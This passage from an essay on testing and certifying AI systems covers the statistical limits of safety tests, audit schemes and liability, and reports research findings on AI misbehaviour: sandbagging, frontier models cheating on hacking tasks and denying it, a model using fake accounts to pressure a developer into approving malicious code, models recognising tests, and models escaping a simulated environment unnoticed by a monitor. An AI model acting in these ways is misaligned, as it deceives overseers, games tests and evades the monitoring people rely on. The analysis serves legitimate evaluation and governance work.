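gRoMA, an extension of RoMA, repeats this for randomly selected pictures from one category, such as pedestrians, then averages the results and calculates a margin of error. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact answer on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and did not finish within the time limit on slightly larger networks.

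That speed would help after an update, because the developer could rerun the same test against the same limit. But the guarantee covers only random disturbances within the chosen range, such as camera noise, and not deliberate attacks. It also doesn't cover anything missing from the selection of pictures. The method starts from pictures that the network already gets right, so someone has to measure its ordinary mistakes separately.

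The guarantee fails if the scores do not follow the assumed curve even after the transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this happens, for example when language models read text with typing errors. Very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Aviation, which the proposal takes as its model, requires failure rates of about one in a billion flight hours. A few thousand altered pictures contain no events that rare, so testers have to take the estimate from the far end of the fitted curve, where they have no data to check it against.

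Averaging over more pictures does not solve this. The margin of error in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of n scores between 0 and 1 lies within t of the true value with confidence C if

n = ln(2 / (1 − C)) / (2t²)

At 95 percent confidence, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 18,400 pictures, and a margin of one in a million requires 1.8 trillion. Levy and Perl call the result a definitive upper bound on the failure rate, but that is too strong because the figure depends on the shape of a curve. The method looks useful for showing that a component rarely misreads noisy images, but it cannot certify a whole car.

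### Models that accept any request

Testers can't even write down the scenario sum for a general-purpose model, because people can type anything and nobody knows how often each request will come. Small differences in wording also matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5 to 20 percent of cases after trivial changes in phrasing. A developer who tested only one phrasing could report a very good score for a model that is much less reliable than the score suggests.

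Clean results are also weaker evidence of safety when someone is trying to cause the failure. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a row, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests like those in the test. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal.

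Testers of agents have to judge a whole sequence of steps, in which each result affects the next. Richard and colleagues reviewed military testing and found eight weakened assumptions. They argue that the main problem is in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Even with a clear claim and accurate results, a developer may have no good reason to believe that the agent will behave in use as it did in the test.

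Another weakness of tests for dangerous abilities is that they measure only what the testers managed to bring out. A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may also be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). In one study, researchers gave models hidden abilities that only a password would unlock, then tried to recover those abilities through further training. According to a summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, training the models not to refuse failed, and so did training them on tasks where they were not holding back. An artificial password may be easier or harder to overcome than a model's own reasons for underperforming.

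Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, and someone who reads only the scores could mistake the cheating for skill. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI gave five frontier models hacking tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one task, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system.

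### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may behave differently once it works out that the person it is talking to is invented. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised four out of five evaluations as tests but disclosed this in 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor had recognised 72 percent and disclosed this in 11 percent. The figures appear in *Evaluation Awareness*, from IAPS, an American policy institute.

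Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that recognition had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company hardly estimated whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, outsiders do not know how far to discount a good result.

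A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the same situation, in which the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and advises testers to count such behaviour as evidence even when the model thinks that nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that misjudges what is real during a test could make the same mistake in use.

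Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations fit the same test results but imply very different behaviour after release, so repeating the same kind of test will not settle the disagreement. Testers could instead make the situations more realistic, or use tools that read a model's internal state, as Anthropic did for its 43 percent figure.

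Testers have also relied on the reasoning that models write down before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that one model solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also work out that it is being tested without writing that down.

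### Which claims have to wait

Tests can prove that a system is dangerous much more easily than they can prove it is safe. If a model gives working instructions for a poison even once, that proves it can, but a model that refuses every time in testing might still give them after release. Tests before release therefore justify stopping a release more often than they justify a general claim that a system is safe.

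| Claim | What tests before release can support | What has to come from use |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within half a metre on a dry, level floor | The whole claim, after enough repeated runs | Whether worn brakes change the result |
| The car injures fewer people than human drivers do | A reasoned estimate, or a measurement after millions of test miles | The real injury rate, city by city |
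| The car kills fewer people than human drivers do | An argument from scenarios and simulation | Hundreds of millions of miles or more |
| The model has a certain dangerous ability | The whole claim, if a test brings the ability out | Nothing further |
| The model lacks that ability | That these testers, with these tools, did not find it | Reports of misuse and repeated tests with better methods |
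| The agent behaves well when it does not suspect a test | Very little | Monitoring of its real work |

Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of their own safety evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its safety argument partly on experience with earlier models and partly on monitoring how staff use the current ones. It lists as limitations that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often than the company has noticed.

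Evidence from use is only as good as the monitoring, however. Robotaxi companies must report any crash in which someone claims an injury, and crashes are hard to overlook. An AI agent's misconduct may leave no obvious trace. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Even so, a developer who waits until after release to verify a claim should first test whether the monitor would detect that the claim was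 false.

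## What does certification add to a developer's own tests?

Certification lets someone other than the developer demand more test runs, object to an easy pass mark or refuse a certificate. Reviewing the developer's report does not make a weak test stronger, so if fifty runs are too few to reveal a rare fault in a delivery robot, more runs are still needed after the review.

| | Bare testing duty | Certification |
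|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually the developer | An independent body |
| Criteria | Often the developer's own pass mark | A standard or a scheme's rules |
| Coverage | The system that the law names | The scope on the certificate, which may be a product, an organisation or a person |
| Legal effect | Skipping the tests breaks the law | None, unless a law or contract provides one |
| When it lapses | The duty continues, and a changed system may need new tests | On a set date, or when the certifier withdraws the certificate |

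Most AI certificates now on offer are voluntary, so a developer without one has usually broken no rule. But EU law gives legal force to the certificates that notified bodies issue for certain products, and a hospital can make a certificate a condition of purchase. Having a certificate doesn't guarantee that a developer has complied with every rule.

### Combining tests, certificates and permission

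Tests can lead to a certificate, to permission or to neither:

- A company tests its recruitment agent, judges the results itself and starts selling. There is no certificate.
- The maker of an insulin pump tests the dosing software, and a notified body reviews the results before issuing a certificate. If the reviewers don't repeat the tests, an error in the maker's data can go unnoticed.
- A software company holds a certificate for the way it manages AI, then releases a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor may never have asked the chatbot a question.
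- A public authority reads a robotaxi company's safety case and lets it operate in one city. The authority judges the argument for these cars on these streets, and does not need a certificate to do so.

A developer with a valid certificate may still have to run its own tests. If it updates an agent every month and the certifier retests the agent every three months, eight of the year's twelve versions reach customers untested by the certifier. If the law requires tests before each significant change, the developer must run them even while its certificate is valid. A law could accept the certifier's tests to avoid duplication, but only for the version and hazards that the certifier examined.

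In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Automatic expiry would work well for assumptions a computer can check, such as the version of the model, but it would be harder to notice that customers had begun using an agent for something new.

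### How a certificate can inform buyers

Developers know things about their systems that buyers can't easily find out. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for certification on this gap, which economists call information asymmetry.

Certification can reveal two kinds of quality that are hidden from outsiders. Outsiders can detect credence attributes only through many observations or at great expense. One rejected applicant cannot tell whether a recruitment agent is biased against older people, but someone with 10,000 decisions might. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a company tested its agent before release, however long they watch. A certifier can collect the 10,000 decisions or inspect the company's records, then share the conclusion with everyone.

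Developers also have less incentive to be careful when customers cannot tell how well an agent was tested. Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and one spends an extra €200,000 on testing. Customers will not pay more for a difference they cannot see, so the careful company earns less. A certificate that its careless rival could not get would help it recover the cost.

The certificate therefore has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents are safe, and a certifier passes 90 percent of the safe agents and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. It certifies 54 safe agents and 12 unsafe ones, so a buyer who picks a certified agent at random has an 82 percent chance of getting a safe one, compared with 60 percent when picking from all 100. If the certifier passed 80 percent of the unsafe agents, the buyer's chance would be only 63 percent, and the certificate would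 be nearly worthless.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate is inaccurate because the system does not meet the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, the system meets the criteria, but meeting them does not achieve the scheme's purpose. For example, a rule that developers must train on a particular diverse dataset could keep them from using a better one when it appears.

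Avoiding the first failure requires assessors who are independent, competent and able to gather their own evidence. Documents alone are a poor substitute for that evidence, as Autischer and colleagues found with their emotion recognition program. Avoiding the second failure requires valid criteria.

Independence also depends on whether a company can go to another assessor after failing. If each assessor wrongly passes 30 percent of unsafe agents, and their errors are statistically independent, a company that can try three assessors has a 66 percent chance of getting an unsafe agent certified.

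There is some evidence that certification can work. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices, and companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and may partly be because well-run companies are more likely to seek certificates.

### What assessors examine

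| Scheme | What assessors examine | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, then whether the procedures work in practice | An organisation's management of AI |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | An AI system |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Technical test results and answers about company processes | No certificate; the result is a report |
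| Malta's government scheme | Development, governance and the handling of failures | A system in one stated use |
| AIUC-1 | Policies, code and logs, plus attacks on the agent | A particular agent |
| UL 3115 | Robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability and human oversight | A product |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known of these standards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then check how well it operates. For example, they might read the procedure for approving a new chatbot, then check who approved the last one. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

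*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the certificate shows that a company has an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, although a certified company will have done much of the work needed to comply. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A company could therefore have excellent procedures but set a lax limit on risk. The audit is still useful if it reveals that nobody at the company tests updates.

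IEEE developed CertifAIEd from an earlier programme, ECPAIS. When Cihon and colleagues examined ECPAIS in 2021, developers were to earn a quality mark by following a checklist, and IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify their applications. CertifAIEd uses assessors trained and authorised by IEEE. Cihon and colleagues recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias. Separate marks would help buyers, because a biased system with good records could still earn a single mark.

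Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. Companies can use it to measure fairness, robustness and explainability and to answer questions about their processes. The report has no overall pass or fail, so a buyer has to interpret it. Singapore has also adopted the international rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

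In 2020, Malta's government offered a certificate for AI systems that came closer to examining safety than a management audit does. According to Cihon and colleagues, most systems needed a software "harness" to control specified failures and a "forensic node", located in Malta, to record what the system did. An accredited auditor had to confirm the regulator's review. Nobody had applied for the certificate by the time they wrote their paper.

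### Certificates for agents and AI products

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for such agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) explains the certification process from the viewpoint of Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard. AIUC first looks for gaps in a company's safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the agent, for example with hidden instructions or attempts to make it leak data, before an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

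Sensiba, another auditing firm, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. Fin, a certified vendor, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months. This schedule suits software much better than a three-year certificate with yearly audits.

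The scheme's weaknesses are mostly in how it is organised. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data are in scope. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. It also helps companies prepare for the tests it runs.

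AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because their insurance would have to pay for the damage. This gives them an incentive to certify carefully, but only for losses that the insurance covers. A bystander who cannot prove what an agent did may never make a successful claim.

UL Solutions, a testing company, certifies products instead. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates under UL 3115, one for an AI agent that manages energy in data centres and the other for a platform that helps run buildings. The company said its assessments confirmed that both systems were robust and reliable and preserved human oversight. It published no test results or pass marks with the announcement, so outsiders cannot check how demanding the assessments were.

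### Uptake and users' trust

Few companies hold an AI certificate. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders worldwide by mid-2026, and notes that ISO keeps no consolidated count. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older standard for information security. *LAAF* (2026) also describes the evidence of adoption as thin. The AI standard has had little time to spread, since *LAAF* dates the first certification by accredited bodies to 2024–2025.

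Certificates for agents are becoming more visible. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies on its public security register could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries.

It is unclear whether certification labels increase users' trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study, but labels had no effect in another, perhaps because participants did not understand them. Labels may also have less effect on people who already trust a system.

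Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them about automotive AI. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. The study tested a label rather than a certificate, but it suggests that a certificate could make a car seem benevolent without helping people judge when to rely on it. A better test of certificates would be whether they lead people to trust safe systems more and unsafe ones less.

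### A draft certificate for robots' judgement

Existing robot standards mostly measure physical behaviour, such as how hard a robot hits someone. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose also certifying whether a robot understands when not to act. If a care home resident says "Give me my insulin", a delivery robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request, without upsetting the resident.

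Their proposal has three layers. A benchmark from Google DeepMind first tests the AI model's grasp of physical safety. An independent body then assesses the whole robot on eight abilities:

- situational awareness
- planning
- human interaction
- self-correction
- handling unfamiliar situations
- energy use
- respect for safety limits
- explaining decisions

Finally, the site's operator authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site. Eide and Holt summarise the reason for this last layer as "capability is not permission". A robot that can carry meals safely in a warehouse canteen still needs separate authorisation to carry them among people with dementia.

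In Eide and Holt's worked example, a meal robot averages 857 points, with safety limits and explanations counting double. It scores 920 for respecting safety limits but only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. It therefore gets a conditional result and works under closer supervision. Separate minimum scores are sensible because otherwise high scores for politeness and energy efficiency could offset a low score for safety. However, Eide and Holt have not fully specified how to build the scenarios, score them or check that assessors agree. Until someone measures how much scores vary between assessors, the robot's 30-point shortfall could simply reflect who assessed it.

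To gain more autonomy, the robot would have to complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently, a robot that needs them at twice that rate would average two in 400 hours and would still pass about 41 percent of the time. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds have no empirical validation.

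The proposal deals well with change. A robot that keeps learning on site may have less autonomy than one whose software is fixed, and evidence from a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private house. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

The certificate and the permission scheme have no legal status. Wybe Labs, the authors' company, drafted both and leaves open who would issue certificates. It would need to keep drafting and issuing separate to avoid the conflicts of interest that Zeltser sees in AIUC-1.

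### Should frontier AI be certified?

Brundage and colleagues argue for independent audits of frontier developers. They say that publishing more information is not enough, because some information has to stay secret and much takes expertise to interpret. For instance, a company that published exactly how its filters block questions about weapons would help people get around them. An auditor could examine the filters in private and publish a conclusion.

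The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its decisions and its internal use of AI, since a model can do damage before release. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. The top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out deception by the company about something important only at the highest level, so no certificate issued today could provide that assurance.

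Some of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, UL Solutions and organisations that evaluate models, all of which could benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look closely at the objections to the paper's argument, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

The most basic objection to certification is that the standards are immature. There is no agreement on how safe a frontier model must be, and a model may recognise a test or hide an ability, so nobody can currently show that a model deserves a certificate calling it "safe". An auditor can establish narrower facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised or protects its models from theft. Cihon and colleagues suggest emphasising durable criteria like these and regularly updating the technical ones.

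One reason to audit developers before certifying models is that a model's certificate might be obsolete after the next update, while a company's way of making decisions changes more slowly. Each new release should still trigger a review. Brundage and colleagues propose such reviews, along with periodic deep audits and automated monitoring.

There are also too few assessors. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor only in February, and auditing a frontier developer is harder than auditing one agent. ISO/IEC 42001 had a similar problem. The standard came out in December 2023, but ISO (2025) didn't publish the special competence rules for its certifiers until July 2025. Governments may not be able to fill the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found most of the 24 countries it assessed weaker in safety evaluation and verification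 than in setting up institutions.

If a law required audits immediately, developers would have to delay releases or hire unqualified auditors. Lawmakers can phase in the requirement, as Illinois is doing, and start with the few largest developers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend accrediting auditors by grade and speciality.

The conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor is harder to fix, because the company can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, follow standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around, and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors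 and could revoke their accreditation. A stronger solution would be to have developers pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the auditor.

Even an honest audit can give false assurance if people misread it. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accountants, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". An assessment of one set of agents at one time cannot establish that the company's agents operate safely in general. Certifiers know about this problem, and Bureau Veritas tells clients with management certificates that the mark covers their management system, not their products. A certificate could prominently state the version tested, the date and the level of assurance, but buyers may still notice only the logo.

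Certification also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues tended to implement certification more fully, because they had the resources to meet the criteria. Cost is a weak objection to certifying frontier developers, at least if the law applies only to companies above a high revenue threshold, as California's main duties do. It is a more serious objection for a five-person company selling an agent. If its customers all demand a certificate, the company may have to spend weeks on an audit before its first sale, even if the agent only sorts invoices and cannot pay them.

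## What happens when a tested or certified system causes harm?

Official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a product harmed people after long testing, or while its maker held a valid certificate or permit. Two of the cases below involve AI: a car that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023. The other two, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the breast implants made by the French company PIP, are useful analogies because the authorities had left much of the checking to the manufacturer or to a private certifier. Conventional flight software contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, and the implants contained no software.

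### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, concluded in its *Highway Accident Report* that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found serious faults in how Uber had designed and run the tests.

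According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven an 11.2-mile loop that included that road about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash and classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

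The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber's system also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

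The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although the company had used dummies to train operators for this situation, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

No authority had certified or approved Uber's tests in Arizona. The state had no application process for such tests, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it kept to a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour, with two people in the car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The new software took into account that people might cross the road anywhere. The NTSB recommended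 that the federal regulator require the self-assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise had permits from California to operate robotaxis without a safety driver and to charge for rides. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

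*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it is usually sensible to pull out of traffic. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff could look at the scene, although a camera showed the woman's legs. The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The parts worked as intended, but the design did not cope with a person trapped under the car.

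Cruise's account of the first impact was also more favorable to the car than the data supported. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the robotaxi as having "braked aggressively". In Koopman's timeline, the robotaxi began braking hard only after it hit the pedestrian, and it could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

Cruise's recall covered 950 driving systems. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out even the higher rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision, so ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault. Once Cruise knew what to look for, it needed about three weeks to assess the problem using simulations and old driving data. A staged test with a dummy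 under the bumper might have revealed the fault before release. Cruise's software update makes the car stay where it is after such a collision.

Cruise's omissions then made matters worse. Its written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, one and ten days after the crash did not mention the dragging. Cruise sent a video that showed it but did not correct the written account until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The California DMV objected in its suspension order that Cruise also failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash.

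California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the cars' performance and the misrepresentation of safety information as reasons for the suspension. The state suspended the permits for driverless testing and public service but let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. Staged permits made this measured response possible, but the state still relied on the company to learn what had happened.

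### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. The day before the first crash, a false reading activated MCAS on the same aircraft, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The aircraft flew again the next day and crashed into the Java Sea.

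Unlike Uber's car, the 737 MAX had a full certificate. The FAA granted it in March 2017 by amending the certificate of a 1967 design. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. However, the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

One reason was that the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing employees, an arrangement that the inspector general concluded did not ensure their independence. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Delegation is hard to avoid when the manufacturer has most of the expertise, as frontier AI developers also do, but it requires an authority that understands the product well enough to challenge the manufacturer's claims.

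The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, blames two Boeing crashes on faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, Boeing's lack of openness, and the FAA's weak oversight. It argues that the rules must be flawed if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, and Congress tightened supervision of delegated work in December 2020. A staff investigation for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions. The inspector general still lists two of its fourteen recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing designs. The same problem arises when AI developers add new abilities to an approved product.

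### PIP's breast implants

In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had assessed PIP's design documents and certified its quality system.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the manufacturer's business records or had the implants tested. PIP could therefore show auditors the approved process and use a different one for the implants it sold. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court sent its founder to prison for fraud.

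The EU's current medical device rules require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. AI auditors should likewise sometimes test the public version of a chatbot without warning, because a developer can easily give them a more cautious one.

### Recalls of medical AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database. Sixty of them, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recalls, with each pairing of a device and a recall number counted separately. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

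About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of this could simply reflect how new many AI devices are, since a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. But the study's survival estimates allow for that and still show a higher risk at the start:

| Time since clearance | Devices recalled for the first time | Average per year |
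|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Second and third years | 3.1 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7 percent | 0.9 percent |

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times higher odds than other companies' devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, though large companies may also sell more units and so find more faults.

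The study supports testing medical AI on patients before release, but it does not prove that such tests prevent recalls, because a developer that skips clinical validation may be careless in other ways too. The study relied on public summaries, so some devices may have had tests that nobody reported. It also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. A company with good monitoring may also recall a device before it hurts anyone, so recalls do not directly measure injuries.

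### Fines and suspensions

| Company | Penalties | Permission to operate or sell |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | No criminal charge; the operator received three years' probation | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days |
| Cruise | $1.5 million from the federal regulator, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 from a state commission | California suspended driverless permits after 22 days |
| Boeing | A 2021 settlement of over $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million | The United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months |
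| PIP | Four years in prison and a €75,000 fine for the founder | France withdrew the implants |

Authorities punished these companies mainly for deception. All three of Cruise's fines concerned what it told officials, not how its car drove. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, also describes a three-year agreement requiring Cruise to set up a safety compliance programme. The criminal charge against Boeing was that employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. A company that tests badly but reports honestly may therefore face no fine, unless a law requires the tests.

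Cruise's fines were also small. The state commission fined it $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The local news site SFist (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, almost four times its fines combined. SFist also reports that the commission declined to investigate the crash independently and relied on a report Cruise had paid for. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than the fines. It had to stop its public service, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

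The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a large company that breaches them can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for frontier models. These fines go to the state, so injured people have to seek compensation separately.

### Compensation under the new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. Under both, injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

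The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their own updates introduce after release, or that arise because they failed to supply updates needed for safety. For example, if an update makes a car slower to brake for pedestrians, the carmaker cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

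Damage includes "medically recognised" harm to psychological health, so a person could claim for diagnosed depression caused by a chatbot, but not for upset alone. Causation would still be hard to prove, as it is in studies of chatbots and loneliness.

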